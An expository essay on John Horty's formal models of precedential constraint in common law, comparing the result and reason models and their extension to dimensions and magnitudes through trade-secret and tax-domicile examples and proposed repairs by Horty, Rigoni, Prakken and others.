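# John Horty on precedent with dimensions, magnitudes and open-textured predicates

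## How past decisions constrain new ones when factors are present or absent

In common law systems, such as those of England and the United States, much of the law comes from court decisions rather than statutes. Under the doctrine of precedent, past decisions constrain later ones. But a later court may *distinguish* a precedent by pointing to a relevant difference between the old dispute and the new one and deciding the other way because of it. Since no two disputes are alike in every respect, a court can nearly always find some difference, so it is puzzling how precedents bind courts at all.

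John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, has been developing a formal account of how past decisions constrain new ones for about fifteen years. Horty (2011), *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, introduced the reason model, which builds on an earlier proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. Roughly, a court that decides a case ranks some reasons above others, and later courts may decide as they like so long as they don't contradict that ranking. Horty later extended the model to features that come in degrees and, with his Maryland colleague Ilaria Canavotto, to concepts whose application is open to dispute. Horty (2025), *The Logic of Precedent*, develops the theory at book length. Most of the material comes from law, but Canavotto and Horty write in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* that they want to understand normative reasoning in general, and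 one of their examples is a pair of parents deciding which child gets ice cream.

### Factors and dimensions in HYPO and CATO

Horty took his way of describing cases from two computer programs that generated legal arguments. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built the first, HYPO, in the 1980s. Ashley and Vincent Aleven followed it in the 1990s with CATO, which taught law students to argue from past cases. Both programs dealt only with claims under US law that the defendant had misused the plaintiff's trade secret.

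HYPO described a dispute by its *dimensions*. A dimension is a feature that takes one of a range of values, ordered by how strongly each favours a side. Examples are the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff had disclosed the secret and the strictness of the plaintiff's security measures. CATO used *factors*, which are simpler. A factor is either present or absent and always favours the same side. "The plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders" is the same factor for the defendant whether there were two outsiders or two hundred. Factors leave out information that might matter to a judge, but they make cases much easier to compare, and Horty's theory began with factors alone.

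Prakken (2021), in *A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint*, describes the moves open to each side in CATO. A side can cite a precedent it won if the precedent shares with the current dispute at least one factor favouring that side. The opponent can respond with a counterexample, meaning a citable precedent that went the other way, or can distinguish the cited precedent. To distinguish it, the opponent can point to a factor in the current dispute that favours the opponent and was absent from the precedent, or to a factor that favoured the precedent's winner and is absent from the current dispute.

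Both programs generated the kind of debate that good lawyers might have, but neither worked out who should win. They also left open when a body of precedents forces an outcome. Answering that requires knowing which of these distinguishing moves a court may rely on and which a lawyer might merely try.

### Cases and the ranking of reasons

Let $\pi$ be the plaintiff and $\delta$ the defendant, and let $s$ be either side and $\bar{s}$ the opposite side. A *fact situation* $X$ is the set of factors present in a dispute, and $X^s$ is the set of factors in $X$ that favour $s$. A *reason* for $s$ is a set of factors that all favour $s$. A reason $R$ holds in $X$ when $X$ contains every factor in $R$ ($R \subseteq X$).

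A *rule* has the form $R \rightarrow s$: the reason $R$ suffices for a decision in favour of $s$. A *case* then has three parts,

$c = \langle X,\; R \rightarrow s,\; s \rangle$, where $R \subseteq X^s$,

namely the facts, the rule on which the court rested its decision, and the outcome. The condition on the right means that a court can only rest its decision on factors that were really there and that favour the winner. A *case base*, $\Gamma$, is a set of cases.

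So far this is bookkeeping. The substance of the theory comes with the *priority ordering*, the ranking of reasons that a decision establishes. For a reason $U$ favouring the loser and a reason $V$ favouring the winner,

$U <_c V$ if and only if $U \subseteq X^{\bar{s}}$ and $R \subseteq V$.

The court held that $R$ was sufficient for the winner despite all the loser's factors in the case, so it ranked $R$ above any reason that the loser could have built from those factors. Any larger reason for the winner that includes $R$ is at least as strong as $R$, so it ranks above them too. The ranking leaves out any reason for the loser that includes a factor absent from the case, because the court never weighed that factor.

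The ordering for a case base $\Gamma$ combines the orderings of its cases, so $U <_\Gamma V$ if and only if $U <_c V$ for some case $c$ in $\Gamma$. A case base is *inconsistent* if there are reasons $U$ and $V$ such that $U <_\Gamma V$ and $V <_\Gamma U$, and consistent otherwise. For example, a case base is inconsistent if one court has ranked deception above disclosure and another has ranked disclosure above deception.

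### The result model and the reason model

Horty states two accounts of constraint in this vocabulary. On the *result model*, which Horty renames the a fortiori model in the book, a precedent binds only if the new situation is at least as strong for the winning side as the old one was. A situation $Y$ is at least as strong for $s$ as $X$ when

$X^s \subseteq Y^s$ and $Y^{\bar{s}} \subseteq X^{\bar{s}}$.

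So $Y$ must keep every factor that helped $s$ and add none that helps the other side. The result model requires a decision for $s$ in $Y$ if and only if the case base contains a case, won by $s$, whose facts stand in this relation to $Y$. This definition uses only the facts and outcome of the earlier case, not its rule $R \rightarrow s$.

The *reason model* uses the priority ordering instead. Starting from a consistent case base $\Gamma$, a court may decide $Y$ for $s$ on the rule $R \rightarrow s$ if and only if

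$\Gamma \cup \{\langle Y,\; R \rightarrow s,\; s \rangle\}$

is also consistent. The model requires a decision for $s$ when the court has no such option on the other side: every reason for $\bar{s}$ that holds in $Y$ would, if the court relied on it, contradict the existing ranking. (Real case law may well contain contradictions already. Canavotto, in *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases*, generalises the model so that it doesn't need the assumption of consistency.)

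The two models can disagree, as a trade-secrets example shows. The precedent comes from Prakken. In the plaintiff's favour, the defendant had obtained the secret by deceiving the plaintiff, who had taken security measures. In the defendant's favour, the information was obtainable elsewhere and the plaintiff had voluntarily disclosed it to outsiders. The plaintiff won, and the court's rule was that deception suffices. The fact situation is {deceived, security measures, obtainable elsewhere, disclosed}, and the rule is {deceived} → $\pi$.

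Now a new dispute arrives with only two factors, {deceived, disclosed}.

On the result model, a precedent for the plaintiff binds only if the new plaintiff has every factor that the old plaintiff had. The old plaintiff had deception and security measures, and the new one has only deception, so the precedent does not bind and the court may decide for either side. The defendant's side is weaker too, because the information is no longer obtainable elsewhere, but the model does not weigh one side's loss against the other's.

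On the reason model, the precedent court ranked {deceived} above {obtainable elsewhere, disclosed}, and therefore also above each part of that set, including {disclosed} by itself. If the new court found for the defendant, its rule would have to be {disclosed} → $\delta$, because disclosure is the only factor in the new case that favors the defendant. But the plaintiff's side of the new case includes deception, so this decision would rank {disclosed} above {deceived}, reversing the precedent's ranking. The enlarged case base would then be inconsistent, so the reason model requires a decision for the plaintiff. Horty works through an example with the same structure, using unnamed factors, in his 2019 paper on dimensions.

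A single additional factor can leave the court free to decide either way. Suppose the product in the new dispute is also reverse-engineerable, which favours the defendant and which the earlier court never weighed. The new court may now decide for the defendant on the rule {reverse-engineerable} → $\delta$, which ranks reverse-engineering above deception and contradicts no earlier ranking. It may also decide for the plaintiff and extend the ranking in that direction. It still may not find for the defendant on the ground of disclosure alone. This is roughly Horty's answer to the opening puzzle. A court can distinguish a precedent, but it must rest its decision on something that the earlier court did not already find outweighed, and by doing so it adds a ranking that will bind later courts.

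### What the court's stated ground contributes

Prakken proves a result that makes the difference between the models easy to see. For a consistent case base, the reason model requires a decision for $s$ in $Y$ exactly when some past case won by $s$, with facts $X$ and reason $R$, satisfies

$R \subseteq Y^s$ and $Y^{\bar{s}} \subseteq X^{\bar{s}}$.

This condition differs from the result model's only in that $R$ replaces $X^s$. The new situation must contain the factors that the court cited, rather than all the factors that favoured the winner. Since $R$ is always part of $X^s$, the reason model requires whatever the result model requires. The two agree completely if every court cites every factor in the winner's favour. Otherwise the reason model can be stricter, and how much stricter depends on how much each court left out of its rule.

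This is important because courts give grounds for their decisions, and lawyers generally think those grounds matter. If the earlier court had heard the same facts and reached the same outcome, but had based its decision on deception and security measures together, the precedent would have the same effect on the result model. On the reason model, it would no longer settle the new dispute, because the court would not have said that deception is enough without the security measures. A court that cites fewer factors therefore constrains later courts more. Atkinson and Bench-Capon credit Horty with the key insight that a decision may need only some of the factors on the winning side. Earlier formal work had represented a precedent by the full set of those factors, which yields only a fortiori constraint.

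The opposing view has a respectable legal tradition behind it. The jurist Arthur Goodhart argued that a precedent binds through the connection between its material facts and its outcome, and that the court's own statement of its reasons matters little. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, follows Horty in linking the result model to Goodhart's view. Someone who agrees with Goodhart will not see the reason model's extra strictness as an advantage.

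### Narrowing an earlier rule

Many legal theorists hold instead that precedents create rules, and that a later court that distinguishes a precedent narrows its rule. Joseph Raz, drawing on A. W. B. Simpson, set two conditions on distinguishing. The later court may only add restrictions to the old rule, and the amended rule must still support the outcome of the case that introduced the old rule and of any later case that relied on it.

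Horty's 2015 paper *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* proves that a model of constraint based on narrowing rules is equivalent to one based on ranking reasons, and the book repeats the result. The trade-secrets example shows why one might expect this. When the product is reverse-engineerable, the later court can amend the old rule to "deception suffices, unless the product is reverse-engineerable". This only restricts the rule, and the plaintiff in the precedent still wins under it. Without that factor, the court would have to write "deception suffices, unless the plaintiff disclosed the secret". That amendment fails because the plaintiff in the precedent had disclosed the secret and would now lose. Both models leave the court with the same options. Horty prefers to think of courts as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons rather than making and modifying rules. The equivalence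 lets him explain the two conditions, which can otherwise look arbitrary, as what a court must observe to respect the ranking.

In Horty's version, the later court restricts the old rule by adding an exception, and the exception is the reason on which it decides for the other side. Read loosely, the two conditions would also let the court amend the rule to "deception suffices if the plaintiff also took security measures", since this restricts the old rule and preserves the old outcome. But the court would then not be bound by the rule in the dispute that has just deception and disclosure, where the reason model requires the plaintiff to win.

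Mullins calls this move restrictive reinterpretation and bases an objection on it. If later courts may reread a precedent as resting on more of its facts than the original court cited, they can keep doing so until every case in the case base rests on all the factors that favoured its winner. The reason model then requires only what the result model requires, and the original court's stated ground has no force. Horty replies that such a rereading overrules the precedent rather than distinguishing it. The formal theory gives him some support, because distinguishing a precedent only adds to the ranking, whereas rereading the trade-secrets precedent deletes the judgment that deception by itself outranks disclosure.

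Mullins accepts that this is a kind of overruling, though a constrained one, since the outcome and part of the ranking survive. He doesn't think calling it overruling settles the problem, because appellate courts do reinterpret precedents. The House of Lords, for instance, narrowed the old doctrine that employers were not liable when one employee injured another. It confined the earlier decisions to employees engaged in the same activity. Mullins suggests that a court's formulation of its reasons constrains later courts informally, through its reception in subsequent cases. That seems a fair description of some judicial practice, but it is a considerable retreat from the claim that the stated ground binds as a matter of logic.

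A court could reach the same result without reinterpreting anything by treating the absence of security measures as a factor that favours the defendant. The precedent did not contain that factor, so the later court may rest its decision on it. If every factor had a negative counterpart, any factor missing from the winner's side would give the other side a new reason, and the two models would coincide. Mullins doubts that factors work like this in general. Bribing the plaintiff's employee counts against a defendant, but not having bribed anyone is hardly a reason to decide in the defendant's favour. *Weakening the Plaintiff's Case Without Strengthening the Defendant's* (Broughton 2025) adds that learning there was no bribery may raise the probability that the defendant will win without giving the court any reason to decide that way. The models differ only if there are cases where one side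 loses a reason and the other side gains none. Such cases are easy to find with plain factors, but they disappear when a feature comes in degrees and every value that is worse for the plaintiff is, by definition, better for the defendant.

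## Features that come in degrees, and why the two models coincide

A factor doesn't record how much of a feature there is, and adding separate factors for different amounts soon gets awkward. Chroust (2025), in *From Cases to Decisions through ASP*, imagines a robot nanny that decides whether a child may stay up late. Suppose it has one factor for at least one hour of screen time and another for at least five hours. Every child with the five-hour factor also has the one-hour factor, so a reason that cites one hour must apply to a child who had five. Horty's original theory treats factors as separate items and doesn't represent such links.

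Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, raised the problem in 1999, and Horty took it up in *Reasoning with dimensions and magnitudes* (2017). In a 2019 paper with the same title, Horty proves that the natural way of adding dimensions makes the result model and the reason model require the same decisions, although Prakken and Giovanni Sartor had written in 1998 that they saw no theoretical objection to adding dimensions to their own model of precedent.

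### Dimensions and magnitude factors

The standard example comes from Prakken and Sartor. A person has lived abroad for a time, and a court must decide whether this changed the person's fiscal domicile, which determines where they owe income tax. The two sides are "change" and "no change". One dimension is the length of the stay in months. Horty added another, the percentage of income the person earned from the foreign country. Higher values on either dimension favour change.

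Formally, a *dimension* $d$ is a set of values with two orderings, one for each side. The expression $p \leq^s q$ means that the value $q$ favours side $s$ at least as strongly as $p$ does. The two orderings are mirror images:

$p \leq^s q$ if and only if $q \leq^{\bar{s}} p$.

So 24 months favours change more strongly than 12 months does, and favours no change less strongly. These orderings only compare values, so they don't determine whether 12 months, taken by itself, is a reason for or against change.

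A *fact situation* $X$ now assigns a value $X(d)$ to every dimension $d$. Prakken calls this requirement a genuine limitation.

A *magnitude factor* $M^s_{d,p}$ is the statement that a situation's value on $d$ favours $s$ at least as strongly as the reference value $p$. It holds in $X$ when

$p \leq^s X(d)$.

For example, $M^{\text{change}}_{\text{months},12}$ means "at least 12 months", and $M^{\text{no change}}_{\text{months},24}$ means "24 months or fewer". The reference value needn't be the value in the current case, so a court considering a 30-month stay can say that 12 months would have been enough.

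A reason for $s$ is now a set of magnitude factors that all favour $s$, and it holds in a situation when all of them do. A case still has the form $\langle X,\; R \rightarrow s,\; s \rangle$, where $R$ must hold in $X$. The priority ordering needs one adjustment. With plain factors, a reason for the winner was at least as strong as the court's reason $R$ if it contained every factor in $R$. But "at least 24 months" is stronger than "at least 12 months" without containing it. Horty therefore uses entailment: $V$ entails $R$ if $R$ holds in every situation in which $V$ holds. The decision then ranks a reason $U$ for the loser below a reason $V$ for the winner as follows:

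$U <_c V$ if and only if $U$ holds in $X$ and $V$ entails $R$.

Both models carry over. For the result model, a situation $Y$ is at least as strong for $s$ as $X$ when

$X(d) \leq^s Y(d)$ for every dimension $d$,

and the model requires a decision for $s$ in $Y$ if and only if $s$ won some precedent whose facts $X$ stand in this relation to $Y$. The reason model keeps its old wording and simply uses the new priority ordering.

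Horty proves that two decisions with opposite outcomes are inconsistent exactly when each court's reason also held in the other case. When both reasons held in both cases, each court ranked its own reason above the other's. If either reason did not hold in the other case, at least one court never weighed the other's reason, so the decisions are consistent.

### The tax-domicile example

In Prakken's version of the example, the taxpayer in the precedent spent 30 months abroad and earned 60% of their income there. The court found a change of domicile on the ground that a stay of at least 12 months suffices. A new taxpayer has spent 24 months abroad and earned 75% of their income there. One would expect the precedent to settle the new case, since the stay is twice as long as the 12 months the court held sufficient and the share of foreign income is higher than in the precedent.

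The result model doesn't require a finding of change, because 24 months is less than 30. What the court said about 12 months doesn't affect the result under this model, and the higher income share can't make up for the shorter stay.

The reason model does no better, even though it takes account of the court's threshold. Suppose the new court finds no change on the ground that the stay was 24 months or fewer. The precedent court ranked "at least 12 months" above every reason for no change that held in its own case. Those reasons include "30 months or fewer", "36 months or fewer" and "60% or less", but not "24 months or fewer", because the taxpayer had been away for 30 months. The new court can therefore rank "24 months or fewer" above "at least 12 months" without reversing any of the precedent court's rankings, so the reason model permits the decision.

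The new court must rest its decision on a cut-off of at least 24 months but below 30. It can't use "30 months or fewer", because that reason held in the precedent and lost to "at least 12 months", which also holds in the new case. It can't use "75% or less" either, because that reason also held in the precedent.

The court has this way out because, on a dimension, any shortfall for one side automatically supplies a reason for the other.

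### Why this always works

The first half of Horty's proof shows that the reason model requires whatever the result model requires. Suppose $s$ won a precedent with facts $X$ and reason $R$, and the new situation $Y$ is at least as strong for $s$ on every dimension. Suppose a court then decides $Y$ for $\bar{s}$ on some reason $R'$. Each magnitude factor in $R'$ sets a reference value $p$ on some dimension $d$, and $Y$ meets it, so $p \leq^{\bar{s}} Y(d)$. Since $X(d) \leq^s Y(d)$, the mirror-image rule gives $Y(d) \leq^{\bar{s}} X(d)$, and therefore $p \leq^{\bar{s}} X(d)$. So $R'$ also held in the precedent. $R$ holds in $Y$ too, because $Y$ is at least as strong for $s$ as $X$. Both reasons therefore hold in both cases, so the decisions contradict each other.

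The other half, which has no counterpart for plain factors, shows that the reason model requires nothing more. Suppose the result model does not require a decision for $s$ in $Y$. Then for every precedent $c$ that $s$ won, there is at least one dimension on which $Y$ fails to be as strong for $s$ as the facts of $c$. Pick one such dimension for each precedent and call it $d_c$. Then collect these weaknesses into a single reason for $\bar{s}$:

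$R^{*} = \{\, M^{\bar{s}}_{d_c,\,Y(d_c)} : c \in \Gamma \text{ and } s \text{ won } c \,\}$.

Each member of $R^{*}$ means "on this dimension, the situation is at least as good for $\bar{s}$ as $Y$ is". All of them hold in $Y$, trivially. But $R^{*}$ does not hold in the facts of any precedent that $s$ won, because each precedent fails the member that Horty's construction chose for it. By the consistency test, a decision for $\bar{s}$ on the ground of $R^{*}$ contradicts none of them. (If $s$ has won no precedents, any reason for $\bar{s}$ that holds in $Y$ will do.)

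A second precedent shows why the court may need to combine several weaknesses. Suppose another court had found a change of domicile after 18 months abroad with 90% foreign income, on the ground that 18 months suffices. The new taxpayer has 24 months and 75%, but the court can no longer rely on "24 months or fewer" alone, because that reason also applied in the 18-month case and the court there found a change anyway. It can instead rely on "24 months or fewer, and 75% or less", which applies to neither precedent, since 30 months is more than 24 and 90% is more than 75%.

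The construction of $R^{*}$ uses only the facts and outcomes of the precedents, not the past courts' own reasons. The result model also uses only those facts and outcomes.

Horty also shows that the change comes from the new representation rather than from anything special about months or percentages. He translates ordinary factor cases into dimensions, using an idea from Bench-Capon's 1999 paper. Each side has one dimension, whose value is the set of factors in the case that favour that side, and adding factors to the set makes the value stronger. The translation changes which decisions the reason model requires, but not which decisions the result model requires.

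With plain factors, the reason model required the plaintiff to win the trade-secrets dispute that had only deception and disclosure. After the translation, the court may find for the defendant on the ground that the plaintiff's set of factors is no stronger than {deceived}. No court could have given this reason before the translation, because any set of factors favouring the plaintiff, however small, could only support the plaintiff.

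### The court's threshold loses its force

The precedent court in the tax example said that 12 months was enough. Yet both models let a later court refuse a change of domicile to someone who stayed 29 months, even if that person earned all their income abroad. The same outcomes would have been open to the later court if the precedent court had said "at least 30 months" or "at least one month".

The threshold still slightly limits the reasons later courts may give. Had the precedent court said "at least 30 months", its reason would not hold for a 24-month stay, and a later court could have denied the change on the ground of "36 months or fewer". The 12-month threshold rules out that ground. But the later court can reach the same outcome by choosing a lower cut-off, so the restriction does little to help the taxpayer.

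Adam Rigoni, who has developed a rival account of dimensions, objected to this consequence early on. In *Dimensions and Values for Reasoning with Legal Cases*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson report that in Horty's first version, the precedent court found a change after a stay of 36 months because the absence was longer than a year. A later court then found no change after 18 months because the absence was under two years. Rigoni found it counterintuitive to allow this, given the precedent court's reason. In Bench-Capon and Atkinson's description, Rigoni treats the one-year threshold as part of the *ratio decidendi*, the ground of a decision that binds later courts, while Horty treats it as *obiter*, a remark in passing.

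It would be odd for a court's stated ground to bind later courts when it leaves out a factor but not when it lowers a number. A court considering a 30-month stay doesn't have to decide what should happen after 13 months, so there is some reason to treat the lower number as a remark in passing, and a later court might reasonably want to look at that question afresh. But the court in the trade-secrets precedent didn't have to decide what deception alone was worth either, and the reason model still holds later courts to its statement. Horty evidently didn't want to stop there, since later in the same paper he looks for refinements that keep the models distinct.

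### Are dimensions reasons at all?

Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2023), in *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint*, think it is a mistake to include dimensions in reasons. In their account, a court first settles the facts from the evidence, then uses the facts to decide which factors are present, then uses the factors to resolve the issues, and finally draws the outcome from the issues. For example, a court might find as a fact that a taxpayer was away for 24 months, and then make the legal judgement that this was long enough to be a factor in favour of a change. On their view, precedential constraint should operate only on factors, so the original reason model needs no change and the coincidence between the two models does not arise.

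One of their arguments is that dimensions record differences that don't matter legally. In CATO, for instance, the number of disclosures made no difference, but publication was a separate, stronger factor. Under Horty's orderings, by contrast, a difference of one month can determine whether a precedent binds a court. Their argument seems to describe correctly how courts treat small differences, but someone still has to decide which differences are small.

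They also argue that a factor always favours the same side, whereas a 12-month absence might favour change when the foreign income is high and no change when it is low. This objection is less damaging to Horty than it looks, because his reasons are magnitude factors. "12 months or fewer" always favours no change, and he doesn't claim that the value of 12 months itself favours either side. But his approach does give both sides a reason to cite whatever the value is. Even a stay of ten years satisfies "ten years or fewer", which formally counts as a reason for no change, though a court would hardly call it one. The same leniency about reasons lets the new court cite "24 months or fewer" in the tax example.

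Many dimensions are easy to turn into factors. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) points out that ten of HYPO's 13 dimensions were really yes-or-no features. For others, a court can divide the scale into ranges, such as a short stay and a long one. But Horty observed that strength on one dimension can be traded for strength on another. A long absence might make up for a low percentage of foreign income, and then no fixed number of months would separate stays that are long enough from those that are not. In 2017, Bench-Capon and Atkinson themselves concluded from such trade-offs that some dimensions could not be reduced to factors and had to keep their magnitudes. They suggested drawing a boundary on a graph of absence against income. In one of their illustrations, no absence below 12 months is enough, and the share of income the taxpayer may earn at home rises steeply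 between 12 and 18 months and more slowly after that.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson's 2023 proposal turns the region on one side of such a boundary into a single factor, "sufficient percentage given absence". Like any other factor, it either applies or does not, and it always favours change, so absence and percentage are traded off before the reason model is applied. Trade-secrets law already has a similar factor, which covers the time, money or both that a defendant can save by misusing a secret. They also add factors for the extremes, since an absence of one month will never be enough and a very long one may be enough whatever the income. If a taxpayer has a sufficient absence but an insufficient percentage, the court ranks one factor above the other in the usual way.

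This accommodates Horty's point about trade-offs, but it doesn't determine where the boundary lies. Precedents show that the factor applies in some areas of the graph and not in others. In the gap between these areas, the parties must argue about whether the percentage was sufficient, and each new decision narrows the gap. The taxpayer with 24 months and 75% is in this gap. The precedent at 30 months and 60% clearly covers longer stays with higher percentages, but this taxpayer's stay is shorter. So if only the facts of the precedents count, the taxpayer is no better off than under the result model.

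It is therefore still an open question whether the court's 12-month threshold should count for anything, but the question now arises when the court ascribes factors. The 2023 paper places precedents on the graph by their facts and gives stated thresholds no role. In the 2017 paper they did have a role, so after the 36-month precedent, a stay between 12 and 36 months created a presumption of change, and a longer stay settled the matter. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021), which also favours two stages, allows precedents to govern the ascription of factors through either the result model or the reason model. But applying the reason model to the months and percentages themselves would bring back the problem that the two stages were supposed to avoid.

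### Consistency in the COMPAS data

The dimensional result model is still useful where decisions come without stated reasons, because such decisions give no threshold for the model to leave out. Van Woerkom (2025), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, applies it to data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in the United States have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. He treats the model as a general account of a fortiori reasoning and implements it with Z3, a program that checks whether sets of logical conditions can hold together. Two records conflict if one person received the low-risk outcome and another the high-risk one, even though the first person's values point at least as strongly towards high risk on every dimension. Van Woerkom also studies how sorting values into bins affects consistency. Binning can create new conflicts. If a 24-year-old and a 29-year-old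 differ only in age and received different outcomes, their records can be consistent, but they conflict once both ages fall into a single bin for people in their twenties.

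## Ways of restoring the force of a court's stated reason

In the tax-domicile example, the precedent court said that a stay abroad of at least 12 months was enough for a change of domicile, yet a later court may refuse a change after 24 months. Horty has proposed three ways of addressing this problem, and Rigoni and Prakken have each offered an alternative. The taxpayer in the precedent spent 30 months abroad and earned 60% of their income there. Two new taxpayers, who each spent 24 months abroad, help to compare the proposals. One earned 75% of their income there and the other earned 50%.

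A repaired model should presumably require a change for the 75% taxpayer. The 50% taxpayer is a harder case, because the court set its threshold when deciding about someone who earned 60% abroad. The earlier court seems never to have weighed a lower share, so the repair closest to the original reason model would leave a later court free to decide either way.

### Limiting the grounds a court may give

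In the 2019 paper, Horty keeps the priority ordering and restricts the choice of rule. One restriction is *separation*. Two rules are separated if no dimension appears in both. The court's new rule must be consistent with the case base and separated from every existing rule that applies to the new situation and supports the other side.

The rule "at least 12 months" applies to both taxpayers, so a decision against either of them must rest on income alone. Against the 75% taxpayer, the court would have to cite "75% or less" or some higher cut-off. Every such reason also held in the precedent and was outweighed there, so the model requires a change. Against the 50% taxpayer, the court can cite "50% or less", which did not hold in the precedent, so it may decide either way.

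These results are desirable, but separation can leave a later court with no permissible decision. Suppose a second court finds no change for someone with 10 months and 90%, on the ground that the stay was 24 months or fewer. The 12-month rule does not apply to a 10-month stay, so the court may cite months, and the two decisions are consistent. Now suppose a later taxpayer has 18 months and 75%. Both earlier rules apply, so neither side can win on months. A finding of no change on "75% or less" would contradict the first decision, and a finding of change on "at least 75%" would contradict the second. No other cut-off avoids the conflict. This can't happen in the original reason model, because a consistent case base always leaves at least one outcome open.

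Horty's other restriction is that the new rule must be *acceptable*, a term he leaves open to interpretation. On one interpretation, a rule is acceptable if it uses only salient reference values. If whole years are the only salient lengths of stay, a court can't refuse a change after 25 months with 75% by drawing the line at 29 months. But it can still refuse both 24-month taxpayers, since "two years or less" is a salient cut-off. So the amount of constraint depends on a list of salient values that has to come from outside the model.

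Horty proves that, under either restriction, the reason model requires the same decisions after he translates factor cases into dimensions as before. The unrestricted model fails this test. In the trade-secrets example, separation stops the defendant from winning on the ground that the plaintiff's set of factors was no stronger than {deceived}, because the precedent's rule already addresses the dimension made up of the plaintiff's factors. The defendant must then rely on the factors that favour the defendant, as in the original model.

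Horty counts a rule as acceptable in this setting only if it translates some rule about plain factors. No such rule lets weakness on the plaintiff's side count in the defendant's favour. The proof for acceptability is less impressive than the one for separation, because the definition of "acceptable" more or less carries the old restriction over to the new setting.

### Changing the priority ordering

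Horty (2020), in *Modifying the reason model*, suggests a modification that keeps the reason model distinct from the result model even with dimensions. (Horty also gives the last chapter of *The Logic of Precedent* to dimensions and magnitudes.) Two diploma theses from TU Wien set out the modified ordering: Chroust's, and Thölke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason Model*. It relies on reversing the court's reason $R$, which means keeping each reference value but switching the side:

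$\overline{R} = \{\, M^{\bar{s}}_{d,p} : M^{s}_{d,p} \in R \,\}$.

Reversing "at least 12 months", a reason for change, gives "12 months or fewer", a reason for no change. The decision then ranks a reason $U$ for the loser below a reason $V$ for the winner as follows:

$U <_c V$ if and only if $V$ entails $R$, and either $U$ holds in $X$ or $\overline{R}$ entails $U$.

Only the last clause is new. It makes the court's reason outrank the reversed reason and anything weaker, as well as the opposing reasons that held in the case's own facts. The idea is that if a court treats 12 months as enough for a change, it must think that reaching 12 months is a stronger reason for change than not exceeding 12 months is for no change.

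Thölke illustrates this with applications to adopt a dog. Tim, whose income is 1,000, succeeds because his income is at least 800. Kirsten's income is 950. Under the old ordering, a court could reject her because her income is 951 or less, a reason that didn't hold for Tim. Under the new ordering, "at least 800" outranks "800 or less". An income of 800 or less is also 951 or less, so "951 or less" is a weaker reason against an applicant, and "at least 800" outranks it too.

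The same step blocks "24 months or fewer" in the tax example, because "12 months or fewer" entails it. Prakken therefore credits the revised model with avoiding the odd result for the 75% taxpayer, which Horty himself had noticed in 2017. But under the ordering the theses define, the court can still cite "24 months or fewer, and 75% or less". This reason did not hold in the precedent, where the stay was 30 months. "12 months or fewer" does not entail it either, since someone who stayed 12 months might have earned 90% abroad. So the precedent doesn't outrank the combined reason, and the court may refuse a change.

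The clause about income adds no real support, because "75% or less" had already lost in the precedent. But the same method works generally. Chroust proves that whenever the revised model lets a court decide for a side, the court can do so by citing every dimension at the new situation's own value. For the 75% taxpayer, that is exactly the combined reason above. The revised model also leaves the court free in the 50% taxpayer's case, where "50% or less" is enough by itself.

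The precedent court could have prevented this by stating its reason as "at least 12 months and at least 60%". The reversed reason would then cover both dimensions and entail the combined reason, so the model would require a change for the 75% taxpayer. Adding a condition therefore makes the precedent bind more, whereas with plain factors a court constrains later courts more by citing less.

Chroust uses the robot nanny example to show the same kind of fault. One child, who had 90 minutes of physical activity and read 30 pages, had to go to bed on time. The stated reason was at most 100 minutes of activity and at most 40 pages. Another child, who had 120 minutes of activity and read 20 pages, was allowed to stay up, and the stated reason was at least 60 minutes of activity. The revised model counts these decisions as consistent. If "at least 20 pages" is added to the second reason, the decisions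 become inconsistent, even though the longer reason applies to fewer children. Chroust proves that adding to a reason never has this effect with plain factors, and argues that leaving a dimension out of a reason should not be enough to make two decisions consistent.

That seems right, and it suggests applying the ordering to each magnitude factor separately. A reason for the loser would then rank below the court's reason if each of its magnitude factors either held in the precedent or follows from the reversed reason. "24 months or fewer" follows from the reversed reason and "75% or less" held in the precedent, so the reason combining them ranks below the court's, and the 75% taxpayer must get a change. The 50% taxpayer's case stays open. On this version, the precedent binds as it would under the result model if its facts had been 12 months and 60%. A threshold stated by the court replaces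 the actual value, which otherwise stands.

Adding a condition to the court's reason can still make a precedent bind in more cases. If the court had said "at least 12 months and at least 40%", its decision would settle the case of the taxpayer with a 50% share, which "at least 12 months" alone leaves open. But this result is easier to defend, because the court would have said expressly that a share below 60% can be enough.

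Chroust proposes a "reduction model". With plain factors, it removes from each precedent any factor that favoured the winner but was not cited by the court, then applies the result model to what is left. Chroust shows that this is equivalent to the original reason model. He then extends the idea to dimensions, where it constrains later decisions more than Horty's revised model does and allows a court to strengthen a reason without creating an inconsistency. He also implements both models in answer set programming, a form of logic programming, and checks the programs against 20 cases he had assessed by hand.

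### Fixing in advance which side a value favours

The trouble arises because any value on a dimension can supply a reason for either side. Rigoni's model prevents this by giving each dimension a *switching point*, a range of adjacent values that favour neither side. Values above the range favour one side and values below it favour the other. When Prakken formalises the model, he gives an example in which a stay of at least 18 months favours change and a stay of at most six months favours no change. The corresponding thresholds for income are 60% and 30%. A third dimension is whether the taxpayer gave up their house, which favours change, or kept it, which favours no change.

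Once the switching points are set, each value is either a factor for one side or neutral, and the original reason model applies almost as it stands. An earlier taxpayer's 30-month stay alone no longer makes a 24-month stay a reason for no change.

In Prakken's example, the taxpayer in the precedent stayed abroad for 30 months, earned 75% there and kept the house. The court found a change on the ground that the stay was at least 24 months. A new taxpayer stayed abroad for 27 months, earned 50% there and also kept the house. The result model leaves this case open because both figures are lower than in the precedent. In Rigoni's model, 50% is neutral, so keeping the house is the only reason against a change. The court in the precedent ranked that reason below a stay of at least 24 months, so the model requires the new court to find a change.

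The outcomes for the two test taxpayers depend on the switching points. If 12 months counts as favouring change, the court must find change for the 75% taxpayer. It must do the same for the 50% taxpayer unless 50% counts as favouring no change, in which case it can distinguish the precedent on that ground.

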